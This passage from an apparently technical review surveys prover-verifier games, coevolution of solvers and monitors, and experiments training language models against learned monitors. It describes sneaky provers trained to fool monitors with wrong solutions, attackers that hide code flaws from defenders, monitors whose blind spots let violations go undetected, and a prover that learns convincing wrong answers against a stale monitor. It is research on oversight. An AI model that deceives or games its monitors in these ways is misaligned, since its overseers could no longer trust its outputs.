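To show sufficiency, suppose the monitor sometimes uses a rule that isn't complete or isn't sound. If it isn't complete, there is a yes question on which no prover can fully convince the monitor. If it isn't sound, there is a no question on which a prover can sometimes fool the monitor, and a prover choosing its best response will do so. Either way, the monitor's loss is above zero. The monitor could bring its loss to zero by committing to a complete and sound rule, expecting the prover to respond with real proofs. The faulty rule therefore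 can't be part of a monitor-led equilibrium.

The second argument fails under simultaneous play because the monitor must take the prover's current messages as given. Switching to a sound rule doesn't help the monitor while the prover still sends empty messages. Nash equilibrium is therefore necessary for a sound protocol but not sufficient.

The logarithmic loss leaves a small gap in the sufficiency argument. Against a perfectly sound monitor, the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does, so sending real proofs when the answer is yes doesn't lower that loss. A monitor that never assigns a probability of exactly zero avoids this problem, and Anil and colleagues smooth the monitor's outputs during training.

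They also analysed whether gradient descent finds the good protocol in a tiny game. The prover receives a bit and is trained to make the monitor answer 1. It can send a proof of 1 only when the bit is 1, a proof of 0 only when the bit is 0, and a blank message at any time. Suppose it starts by sending only blanks, so the monitor gives a blank a 50% chance of meaning 1. A proof of 1 makes the monitor more likely to answer 1 than a blank does, so the prover begins to send proofs when the bit is 1. Once half the 1s come with proofs, a blank means 1 only a third of the time, which increases the advantage of sending a proof. Eventually every 1 comes with a proof, and the monitor learns to treat a blank as 0.

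A prover that moves first accounts for the monitor's reaction. If it sent proofs for some 1s, its blanks would become less convincing for all the 0s. Sending proofs for half the 1s would raise its average loss from 0.69 to 0.82, so it keeps sending blanks. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the good protocol when the players move simultaneously and to blanks when the prover moves first, although their proof for simultaneous play assumes that the monitor learns much faster than the prover.

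### Later versions of the game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, extended the game from yes-or-no questions to worked solutions of mathematics problems. The prover is randomly assigned a helpful role, in which it should convince the monitor with correct solutions, or a sneaky role, in which it should do so with incorrect ones. The monitor's loss can be any function that is lowest when its verdict matches the ground truth. The prover's reward need only be higher for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and higher for more convincing solutions among those that fit. They proved that a monitor-led equilibrium is still necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness if the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions.

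The sneaky role also addresses the shortage of violations in a fully aligned population. A sneaky prover gets a higher reward for a wrong solution that the monitor catches than for a correct one that it accepts, so the prover keeps producing violations for the monitor to learn from even when none succeed. However, this training deliberately teaches a model to deceive.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) questions the demand for perfect soundness, which means that a protocol never reaches a wrong verdict when the correct answer is no. In complexity theory, such a protocol can handle only problems in the class NP, where every yes answer has a short proof that is easy to check. Allowing a small chance of error and several rounds of questions extends this to PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, which researchers believe is a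 far larger class. The paper calls a protocol valid if its completeness error (the highest chance of a wrong verdict when the correct answer is yes) and its soundness error (the highest chance when it is no) add up to less than 1.

They showed that Anil and colleagues' equivalence breaks down once errors are possible. In their example, the monitor accepts every yes question when the prover argues well, and accepts a no question at most 5/8 of the time. The protocol is valid but isn't an equilibrium, because on one no question the prover can switch to messages that fool the monitor 5/8 of the time instead of 3/8.

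A monitor that minimizes average loss can also neglect rare violations. Suppose the answer to 99% of questions is yes, and the monitor's only useful check passes 80% of good arguments and 40% of bad ones. The monitor can mix this check with accepting everything. Average loss is lowest when the check has a weight of 5%, at which point the monitor passes 97% of violations.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the averages with worst cases. Let $W_1$ be the monitor's highest error probability on any yes question and $W_0$ its highest on any no question:

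$$L_{\text{monitor}} = W_1 + W_0, \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = W_1 - W_0$$

In the example above, using the check every time now gives a loss of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, while the 5% mixture gives 0.98, so the monitor does better with the check. With these losses, they proved that a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate monitor-led equilibrium. They set the tolerances loosely enough that any protocol with a total error below 1 qualifies, so the 5% mixture is valid too. Classical protocols can reduce such errors by repeating the check with fresh randomness, but repetition doesn't help with a neural network that makes the same mistake every time.

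Their protocol also lets the monitor ask questions, which can make a weak monitor much more capable. In one experiment, the models had to decide whether two graphs (networks of points and links) have the same structure. The monitor can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, which it couldn't do if the prover sent only a single message. In another experiment, GPT-4o helped the smaller GPT-4o-mini judge whether Python programs contained a subtle bug. Multi-round questioning raised accuracy by around 11% over a monitor trained alone. These results don't test the theorem directly, since Hammond and Adam-Day trained the models without their proposed methods for worst-case losses and monitor-led equilibria.

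Training a prover to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate than training it for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. To reduce this loss, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate solving from explaining. They first train a solver only for correctness and freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's solutions in a form the monitor can check, without changing the final answer. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and writes a solution that supports a wrong one. In theory, the equilibrium when the monitor moves first guarantees that the translator keeps the solver's answers and that the monitor accepts the correct ones and rejects the wrong ones.

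This guarantee doesn't improve the solutions. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator presents the wrong answer and the monitor should reject it. On school mathematics problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. An ordinary prover, trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' prover, scored 22.3%. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

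### What the proofs assume

All the guarantees require a prover that can find the monitor's flaws. If a trick would fool the monitor but no available prover can discover it, the monitor's loss is still zero and training doesn't correct it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore define soundness against provers from the same model family as the helpful one, so the guarantee doesn't cover a more capable model trained later. They also acknowledge that real language models are probabilistic and can't represent every function from problems to solutions.

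The argument for sufficiency also requires that a sound monitor be achievable, because it compares a faulty monitor with one that has zero loss. If no zero-loss monitor is achievable, a monitor-led equilibrium only picks the best of the faulty ones. Kim and Lee assume that the monitor could perfectly classify solutions as correct or incorrect. For a mathematics problem with one right answer, such a monitor could find the answer itself by trying candidates, so it would hardly need a prover. Anil and colleagues assume only that the monitor can recognise a good proof, which is more realistic where checking is easier than solving. Many rules for real programs have no complete and sound check that a small model could learn, and a finite set of tests is not such a check.

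Finally, the prover has to choose an exact best response. If training stops early, a faulty monitor may look sound because the prover hasn't found the fault. If the losses are averages, even an exact best response protects only against mistakes on questions that occur in training, because a mistake on a question with zero probability doesn't add to the loss.

### What alternating training approximates

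The training loops described so far alternate between the two sides and treat the opponent as fixed during each update. If such a loop settles, neither side can improve through small changes of its own, which makes the result at best a local Nash equilibrium. The monitor hasn't led, because its updates ignore how the prover will respond. A leading monitor would follow a different gradient. If $\theta_m$ and $\theta_p$ are the weights of the monitor and the prover, and $\theta_p^*(\theta_m)$ is the prover's best response, then

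$$\frac{dL_{\text{monitor}}}{d\theta_m} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{monitor}}}{\partial \theta_m} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{monitor}}}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{d\theta_p^*}{d\theta_m}$$

Ordinary alternating training uses only the first term. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the second term requires working with the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover. For a prover with 7 billion weights, the matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. There are approximations that take less compute, but some may fail to converge.

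The relative speed of learning matters too. For the monitor to lead, the prover has to learn faster, so that it stays close to a best response. Anil and colleagues did the reverse in their simplest task, updating the monitor five times for each prover update. They were looking for a Nash equilibrium, and the extra updates helped stop the monitor from ignoring the prover's messages early in training, as did training the prover on the underlying task beforehand. Both measures help avoid the coordination problem, which a leading monitor wouldn't have in theory. In the image task they moved closer to monitor leadership, allowing up to 15 prover updates per round once the monitor was doing well.

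Agarwal and colleagues built a reward controller that makes the designer move first instead, because it evaluates rewards only after both models have adapted to them. The auditor's updates still don't account for how the solver will respond.

A designer can also check after training whether the pair reached a monitor-led equilibrium, by freezing the monitor and continuing to train the prover against it, as Anil and colleagues did. If the prover finds new ways to win, the monitor wasn't sound and the pair hadn't reached that equilibrium. If it finds none, the monitor may still have flaws that this attack was too weak to discover.

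## Do the two populations settle down, or chase each other in circles?

Two populations usually chase each other in circles if each adapts only to the other's current members and the game's only equilibrium is mixed. Storing past opponents, selecting less aggressively and penalizing large changes can help them settle, though each method has drawbacks. Researchers have proved that some coevolutionary algorithms reach an equilibrium and stay there, but only in games far simpler than training neural networks.

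### One loop of violating and auditing

With its original rewards, the solver-auditor game has an equilibrium at 40% violations and 25% audits. Let $v$ be the share of solvers that violate and $q$ the share of monitors that audit. Violating earns a solver $0.5-2q$ more than complying, and auditing earns a monitor $1.5v-0.6$ more than not auditing. If both populations are very large and their members copy peers with higher payoffs, the shares change at the rates

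$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v(1-v)(0.5-2q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(1.5v-0.6)$$

These equations are called replicator dynamics. The factor $v(1-v)$ appears because copying changes nothing when everyone already behaves the same way. The table shows one loop, starting when 80% of solvers violate.

| Stage | Violations | Audits | Undetected violations, as a share of all answers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
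| Violations peak | 80% | 25% | 60% | Auditing rises and violations start to fall |
| Auditing peaks | 40% | 62% | 15% | Violations keep falling and auditing starts to lapse |
| Violations reach their lowest point | 8% | 25% | 6% | Auditing keeps lapsing and violations start to return |
| Auditing reaches its lowest point | 40% | 4% | 38% | Violations keep rising and auditing starts to recover |

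The loop then repeats forever. The two equations keep the product $v^{0.6}(1-v)^{0.9}q^{0.5}(1-q)^{1.5}$ constant. This product is largest at the equilibrium, so populations that start anywhere else can't reach the equilibrium.

The averages do match the equilibrium. Dividing the first equation by $v(1-v)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = 0.5-2q$$

After a full loop, $v$ returns to its starting value, so the left side sums to zero and $q$ must have averaged 25%. The same argument gives an average of 40% for $v$, and undetected violations average 30%, as they do at the equilibrium. But no single generation is at the equilibrium. A designer who stops training when violations peak gets a population in which 60% of answers are undetected violations. To get the average behaviour, the designer would have to save versions from the whole loop and pick one at random for each task.

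Finite populations with random mutation don't follow these loops exactly. Their oscillations may die down or continue, and a strong strategy may look weak if scored at a bad moment in the cycle (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025, *Governing Strategic Dynamics*).

### Why training steps can spiral outwards

Gradient training moves in separate steps. Suppose each round adds $\eta(0.5-2q)$ to $v$ and $\eta(1.5v-0.6)$ to $q$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step is a straight line in the direction the loop is heading at that moment, so it ends slightly outside the loop. To see by how much, measure the distance $D$ from the equilibrium with

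$$D^2 = 1.5(v-0.4)^2 + 2(q-0.25)^2$$

Each round multiplies $D^2$ by $1+3\eta^2$, so the path spirals outward at any step size, though more slowly when the steps are smaller. With $\eta = 0.1$, a loop takes about 37 rounds and ends 72% further out than it began. With $\eta = 0.01$, a loop ends about 6% further out.

The result changes if the two sides take turns, so that the monitor's step uses the solver's new value. With small steps, the two populations then keep circling the equilibrium at roughly the same distance. If each turn lasts until one side has reached a best response, the swings are as large as possible, and each population switches entirely from one option to the other.

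### Four ways coevolution fails

Cycling requires a circular pattern of wins, known as intransitivity, like the one in the earlier example of hard-coded programs. Disguised hard-coders get past text scanners, re-runners catch disguised hard-coders, patched programs get past re-runners, and text scanners catch patched programs.

*A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (Ficici and Pollack, 2003) defines forgetting as a population's loss of an ability that it later needs again. While patched programs dominate, re-running catches nothing, so the monitors that rely on it may die out. When disguised hard-coders return, the monitors have to discover re-running again.

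A population overspecialises when it adapts to a few features of its current opponents and neglects everything else. Sato and Arita, in *Application of Fitness Sharing to Focusing on Coevolutionary Algorithms*, treat this as a risk of focusing, in which opponents test each other's weak points. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, report a similar problem in language models. They trained attackers to hide security flaws in code and defenders to find them, and a single attacker-defender pair collapsed onto one strategy, after which neither side learned.

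Disengagement occurs when one side wins so completely that scores no longer separate better members from worse ones. If the monitors catch every violation, a program that almost escaped detection scores no higher than one whose violation was obvious, so selection can't favor it. Shi and colleagues call this detachment and add that it can start when one population evolves much faster than the other.

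A training curve may not reveal any of these failures. Pahwa and colleagues found that the defender's reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) adds a fixed set of opponents as an external benchmark. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack store past generations and play every member of each one against every member of the opposing generations. They then check whether the newest generation does better than the oldest against the same opponents. If it doesn't, the population has gone in a circle or got worse. They score whole populations because looking only at each generation's champion can hide a decline among the rest.

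### Tax schemes against audit rules

In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) coevolved tax schemes with rules for deciding what to audit. Their main test case was a real scheme called iBOB. It exploits an asset's basis, roughly what the owner paid for it. Tax is due on the sale price minus the basis.

In their example, Mr Jones owns most of a hotel through two partnerships. His share is worth $198 and has a basis of $119, so a sale would give him a taxable gain of $79. Before the sale, a family trust he controls buys the share in the partnership that owns the hotel. It pays with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honour. A tax election then lets the trust raise the basis to $198, so when the partnership sells the hotel, there is no taxable gain on that share.

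Each solution is a list of integers, which a grammar turns into transactions. At every choice, the program divides the next integer by the number of options and uses the remainder to pick one. For example, with five parties numbered from 0 to 4, the integer 11 selects party 1. A simulator carries out the feasible transactions and calculates the deductible loss $d$, which is high when the scheme avoids a lot of tax.

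Each monitor is an audit score sheet, a list of weights for different kinds of suspicious event. The weights $a_i$ add up to 1, to represent limited auditing resources. If event $i$ happens $f_i$ times in a scheme, the audit score is

$$s = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Hemberg and colleagues treat $s$ as the likelihood of an audit, although repeated events can push it above 1. The two fitness functions are exact opposites:

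$$F_{\text{scheme}} = d(1-s), \qquad F_{\text{sheet}} = -d(1-s)$$

They ran 100 schemes against 100 score sheets for 100 generations and repeated this 100 times. Every member faced half of the opposing population. The results depended on what the score sheets could detect:

- **No weight for iBOB.** The sheets covered three other suspicious patterns. In 34% of runs the schemes found iBOB, which took over because no sheet could detect it, and the weights then stopped changing. In the other runs, either the sheets kept the schemes at their lowest fitness or the two populations oscillated.
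- **A weight for iBOB as well.** The sheets now covered every profitable scheme. The schemes stayed at their lowest fitness and the weights barely moved.
- **The lowest weight forced to zero.** Every sheet now had a blind spot. A scheme that used it spread quickly, the sheets shifted their weights more slowly, and another scheme then exploited the new blind spot. The oscillation continued throughout the runs.

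Hemberg and colleagues describe the second result as convergence. It also looks like disengagement, since the scores were flat and gave the schemes no direction for improvement. They warn elsewhere in the paper that audit sheets can become too hard for any scheme to pass.

They designed the third experiment to produce oscillation, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't predict how real taxpayers behave. Each sheet had to leave something uncovered, as scanners and re-runners do, so only a mixture of sheets could cover everything. The fitness functions do penalise some false alarms. If a set of transactions leaves a taxable gain, $d$ is negative, so a sheet loses fitness by giving that set a high audit score.

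### Remedies and their costs

Memory can, in principle, help the two populations settle down. Hart and Mas-Colell (2005), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, showed that players who don't know each other's payoffs can find an equilibrium if they experiment at random and remember some past play.

The hall of fame, a simple form of memory, saves the best member of each population after every generation and scores later members against a sample of these champions as well as against current opponents. Rosin and Belew (1997) tested it on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*. A monitor that can no longer catch disguised programs loses points whenever it meets one from the archive, which reduces forgetting and makes it harder for the populations to repeat a cycle. The method requires extra evaluations and a growing archive.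 If 900 of 1,000 stored champions use the same trick, random sampling also gives the rarer tricks little weight.

Rosin and Belew's competitive fitness sharing targets overspecialisation. Each opponent is worth one point, which everyone who beats it shares equally. If $C(m)$ is the set of violations that monitor $m$ catches and $N_s$ is the number of monitors that catch violation $s$, the monitor's score is

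$$F(m) = \sum_{s \in C(m)} \frac{1}{N_s}$$

Suppose nine monitors catch only a disguised program and a tenth catches only a patched one. Ordinary scoring gives each monitor one point. Sharing splits the point for each program among the monitors that catch it, so the nine get 1/9 each and the tenth gets a full point, and the rare skill can spread. But sharing requires the whole population's results against each opponent, and it may reward a monitor for catching an oddity that hardly matters.

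Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory stores a mixed strategy instead of a list of champions. It works in four steps:

1. Keep a set of strategies and the equilibrium mixture over that set.
2. Search for a new strategy that beats this mixture on average.
3. If the search finds one, add it and recalculate the mixture.
4. Keep the strategies that the new mixture uses, and hold others in a reserve of limited size.

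A memory built up against both disguised and patched programs would keep both scanners and re-runners, even if one kind was useless against the current programs. This deals with forgetting and cycling as long as the reserve is large enough. The original version required both players to choose from the same strategies. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006), in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, extended it to games where the players have different roles, as solutions and monitors do.

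The drawback of Nash memory is that the algorithm has to play the stored strategies against each other and solve the resulting game. The search in step 2 can be harder still. Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for computer resources (*Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt*). They proved that deciding whether a strategy can reach a given payoff against one fixed opponent is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

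John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock's remedy for disengagement, from 2004, limits how hard opponents press. Let $x$ be a monitor's score divided by the best monitor's score in that generation. Selection then uses

$$F(x) = \frac{2x}{k} - \frac{x^2}{k^2}$$

where the designer sets $k$ between 0.5 and 1. Fitness is highest at $x=k$. With $k = 0.75$, the strongest monitor has a fitness of 0.89, the same as one that scores half as well, and a monitor at 75% of the top score has a fitness of 1. The solutions therefore keep meeting monitors that some of them can beat. This is an awkward remedy when the monitor is the product, because it deliberately favours weaker monitors. The designer could save the strongest ones separately for use after training. A milder option is to grade near misses. Pahwa and colleagues use the defenders' confidence instead of a yes-or-no vote, so two undetected attacks can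 still earn different rewards.

Training against past snapshots applies the hall of fame idea to neural networks. In one version, fictitious play, each side learns a best response to the average of all its past opponents. That average changes less as history accumulates, which dampens sudden swings but also makes each side slow to react to a new trick. Storing full copies of large models takes a lot of space. Pahwa and colleagues avoid this by training small add-ons, each about 0.1% of the model's size, on top of one frozen model. They also freeze a committee of opponents while the other side trains, and use historical opponents to measure progress.

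Regularisation penalises a player for moving away from a reference strategy. Pahwa and colleagues use a KL penalty, which grows as a model's output probabilities diverge from those of the original model. The audit game shows the effect with a simpler penalty. Suppose each gradient step also includes a pull of strength 0.5 towards a reference of 50% violations and 50% audits:

$$\Delta v = \eta\,[0.5-2q-0.5(v-0.5)], \qquad \Delta q = \eta\,[1.5v-0.6-0.5(q-0.5)]$$

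With $\eta = 0.1$, the spiral turns inward instead of outward, but it settles at 33% violations and 29% audits, which isn't an equilibrium of the original game. Using that point as the next reference and training again gives 38% violations and 24% audits, so repeated rounds can remove the error, though this takes more training. A strong penalty also slows learning, including of useful new behaviour.

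Shi and colleagues combine memory with a steadier score. Each population keeps one reference individual, or marker. An opponent's fitness depends on its results against both the marker and the current population, and the marker changes only when certain criteria are met. They tested the method on versions of rock-paper-scissors with 3, 100 and 1,000 strategies. With 100 strategies, it came closer to the equilibrium than any other method tested. With 3, a gradient method that corrects for recent changes in the gradient came about 100 times closer. With 1,000, their method hardly improved on its starting point, while a method that repeatedly adds approximate best responses to a stored set came about ten times closer.

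### Proofs about reaching an equilibrium

The main theorems come from Per Kristian Lehre's group at the University of Birmingham. Lehre (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, analysed a game called BILINEAR. The players choose strings $x$ and $y$ of $n$ bits, and only the numbers of 1s, $|x|$ and $|y|$, matter:

$$g(x,y) = |y|\,(|x|-\beta n) - \alpha n|x|$$

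One player maximizes $g$ and the other minimizes it. The first should add 1s to $x$ when $|y|$ is above $\alpha n$, and the second should add 1s to $y$ when $|x|$ is below $\beta n$. This has the same structure as the audit game. If $|x|/n$ is the violation rate and $|y|/n$ is the share of answers not audited, the example with 40% violations and 25% audits corresponds to $\beta = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.75$.

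Lehre's algorithm, PDCoEA, keeps $\lambda$ strings on each side and creates each new pair as follows:

1. It draws two pairs at random, $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$.
2. It keeps the first pair if $x_1$ does at least as well as $x_2$ against $y_1$, and $y_1$ does at least as well as $y_2$ against $x_1$. Otherwise it keeps the second.
3. It flips each bit of both strings with probability $\chi/n$, so that each string changes by $\chi$ bits on average.

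This comparison can itself be circular, with each of four pairs beating the next and the last beating the first. Even so, Lehre proved that the algorithm gets close to the equilibrium in polynomial time under these conditions:

- The target is within $\varepsilon n$ bits of the equilibrium, with $\alpha-\varepsilon > 4/5$ and $\beta < \varepsilon$.
- The population size $\lambda$ is at least $2000\ln n$ and grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$.
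- The mutation rate is $\chi = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{42}{41(1+\delta)}$ for a constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1/41, which keeps it below about 0.012.

The algorithm then needs more than the order of $r\lambda^3 n$ interactions with probability at most about $1/r$. This bound shows how the time grows, but it is far too loose for planning a run. For 100-bit strings, it requires a population of more than 9,200 and allows over $10^{15}$ interactions. In Lehre's own experiments, the algorithm found the exact equilibrium for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with suitable settings.

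For auditing, the first condition means that the equilibrium violation rate and audit rate must add up to less than 20%, so the theorem doesn't cover the example with 40% and 25%. The theorem also applies only until any pair first comes close to the equilibrium, so it doesn't show that the populations stay there.

Too much mutation makes success almost impossible. In PDCoEA, selection gives each string fewer than two offspring on average. If the mutation rate $\chi$ is above $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), more than half of the offspring contain mutations, so a good string can't maintain its numbers. Lehre proved that the algorithm then needs exponential time on any problem that doesn't have too many solutions. In their attacker-defender experiments, Lehre and colleagues used a rate of 0.3 and populations of 500, but they acknowledge having no proof that these settings meet the conditions for fast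 progress.

*Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) studies DIAGONAL, a game in which a design beats any test case with fewer 1s than itself. Because the outcomes are only wins and losses, nearly every design looks equally bad against the hardest test. The paper proves that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm can't solve the game efficiently, but a coevolutionary one that alternates between the two sides can in expected polynomial time. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (2024) covers impartial combinatorial games, such as Nim, in which both players have the same available moves. It proves that with a large enough population, the algorithm's runtime is very likely to be at most proportional to the population size times a quantity that depends on the game's positions and moves.

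### Proofs about staying there

Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, asked when an algorithm keeps an equilibrium that it has found. Their results for specific algorithms concern strict equilibria, in which a player who changes strategy alone always does worse. Pair every member of one population with every member of the other, and let $\gamma$ be a share of these pairs. An algorithm is $\gamma$-stable if, whenever at least that share starts at the equilibrium,

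$$\Pr\big(T \le e^{\delta\lambda}\big) \le e^{-\delta\lambda}$$

Here $T$ is the first later generation in which the share is $\gamma$ or less, and $\delta$ is a positive number that doesn't depend on the population size. So larger populations keep the equilibrium exponentially longer.

Let $u$ be the chance that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged. For PDCoEA and a game with one strict equilibrium, the algorithm is stable if

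$$u > \frac{1}{(3\sqrt{\gamma}-2\gamma)^2}$$

The condition is easiest to meet at $\gamma = 9/16$, where mutation must leave more than 79% of pairs unchanged. That allows at most about 0.12 bit flips per string on average. If mutation leaves less than a quarter of pairs unchanged ($u < 1/4$), the equilibrium soon disappears almost completely from the populations. For long strings, this corresponds to a mutation rate above $\ln 2$, the same threshold Lehre found for exponential runtime. Benford and Lehre tested two algorithms on three games with populations of 10,000, and the observed boundary between stable and unstable runs always lay between their proven limits.

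These stability guarantees don't apply to the audit game's equilibrium or to the all-honest equilibrium with scanners and re-runners, because neither is strict. In each, at least one player can switch strategies without losing anything.

Benford and Lehre (2025) showed that, in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, an algorithm that is stable and reaches the equilibrium quickly has low average regret. Regret is the payoff a player loses by not always using the single strategy that was best in hindsight. *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) proves that a coevolutionary algorithm has sublinear regret when players see only the payoffs of the strategies they try. This means that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

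Shi and colleagues also proved that their marker method enters the neighbourhood of an equilibrium much faster than it leaves. The expected time to leave grows exponentially as random disturbances get smaller. Their proof assumes that both players have the same strategies and exactly opposed preferences, but the audit game meets neither condition.

Neural networks are even further from these assumptions. The Birmingham theorems mostly concern bit strings or small sets of moves, random mutation, and payoffs the algorithm can look up exactly. A language model has billions of weights, learns by gradient steps from noisy rewards, and has to handle many prompts at once. Populations of language models are also tiny. Pahwa and colleagues trained four attackers and four defenders, and a guarantee that strengthens exponentially with population size offers little at that scale. Their mathematical result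 describes how much the training signal varies, and they say it isn't a proof of convergence.

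## When language models were trained against learned monitors, did they behave better?

Usually they did, at least on the measures the researchers chose. In most of these experiments, models gave fewer wrong or rule-breaking answers when trained against a monitor that had learned from an opponent than when trained against a fixed reward. But one of the largest improvements came mainly from a model declining to answer, and some violations may only have become harder to detect.

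### A programming model that learned to decline

Agarwal and colleagues tried their solver-auditor game on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model. Given a programming problem, the solver either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or raised no objection. Submitting a wrong program counted as a violation. In each of 80 rounds, the solver and then the auditor trained for 75 steps each, using whichever of the eight sets of rewards the controller had picked.

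They compared this with three simpler methods. Two kept the auditor but fixed the rewards, one at the controller's default values and the other at zeros and ones. The third trained the solver alone for the same total number of steps. The table shows how often each solver submitted a wrong program on 200 held-out problems, with eight attempts per problem.

| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts |
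|---|---|
| Start of training | 61.9% |
| Auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Auditor, fixed binary rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the solver learning to decline problems it was likely to get wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the final solver to answer every held-out problem, it failed on 58% of them, only slightly below the error rate at the start. It failed on 86% of the problems it would otherwise have declined. These figures imply that it declined roughly a third of the problems.

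The same thing happened on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming contests. The solver submitted wrong programs for 56.75% of them, compared with 84% after training with fixed binary rewards and 85.25% for the original model. When forced to answer, it failed on 85%, so it was no better at solving these problems than the original model. It also solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with binary rewards. It scored lower than the original model on the designer's own scale, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to how often it declined. That scale gives 0.1 for declining and 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches, so a system that submits wrong programs and catches them can outscore one that declines.

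Declining is better than submitting a wrong program, but it is an easy way to reduce errors. In another run, Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining. On the held-out problems, it ended up declining in 97.5% of its attempts, submitting a wrong program in 1% and a correct one in 1.5%.

It isn't clear how much of the main result depended on the auditor or on the controller's choices. With binary rewards, and in the main solver-only run, declining and submitting a wrong program both received zero reward, so the solver had no reason to decline. The default rewards gave 0.1 both for declining and for a wrong program that the auditor missed. Since the auditor in that run almost stopped objecting, guessing was at least as good as declining.

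The controller's run had different incentives. It used each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times, so the average reward was about 0.17 for declining and 0.02 for an undetected wrong program. At those averages, declining earns more than a hopeless guess even if the auditor does nothing. Fixing the rewards at those averages might therefore have worked about as well, but none of the main comparisons tests this. The controller's final estimates of the eight sets were nearly equal (0.260 to 0.278), so there is little evidence that it found one set much better than the others.

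The solver kept most of the improvement when it was paired with the original auditor. On the designer's scale, the original pair scored −0.053, the final solver with the original auditor scored 0.176, and the final solver with its own auditor scored 0.213. The auditor's objections were less useful for repairing programs. When Agarwal and colleagues showed them to the solver and asked for a revised program, it fixed 10 wrong programs and broke 13 correct ones. The solver trained with binary rewards fixed 15 and broke 4.

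Agarwal and colleagues trained each variant only once. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for random variation between training runs, so another run could have given different results.

### Making mathematics solutions easier to check

An earlier experiment by Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions that a weaker monitor could check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round had three steps:

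1. Starting from its original weights, the monitor learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover, also starting from its original weights, trained against this monitor. A prompt assigned it the helpful role half the time and the sneaky role the other half.
3. Kirchner and colleagues added solutions from the new prover to the next monitor's training examples.

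Only the archive of solutions carried over from one round to the next. The helpful prover became more accurate in later rounds even though it started each round from the same weights, which suggests that better monitors helped it learn. Later rounds tended to last longer, though, because each ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones.

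The prover's solutions were easier to check but less often correct. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. But that model's solutions became hard to follow, as it began solving each problem in several ways and later wrote mostly unintelligible text that still ended in the correct answer.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small monitor could check were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when they came from later rounds. By the last round, the prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

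People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. This result is weaker because it comes from a ten-person pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The participants judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice should have made them more accurate, but fatigue could explain the decline. GPT-4's ratings also suggest that the sneaky solutions became subtler, with the worst part of a typical solution remaining clearly wrong while the rest became more sound.

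The training therefore made honest solutions more legible and dishonest ones more convincing. Both roles use the same weights, so changing the prompt is enough to make the model write deceptive solutions.

The monitors also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one, and these provers generally needed more training steps to fool monitors from later rounds. Training went similarly with monitors that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A monitor as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds.

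In a variant without roles, the prover's only reward was the monitor's score, which is closer to how developers usually train a model against a learned reward. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added its solutions to the next monitor's training examples. This drop in accuracy generally took longer in later rounds, and eventually some monitors could be used for 8,000 steps without it. Updating the monitor therefore helped, but a prover trained long enough against an early monitor learned to write convincing wrong answers.

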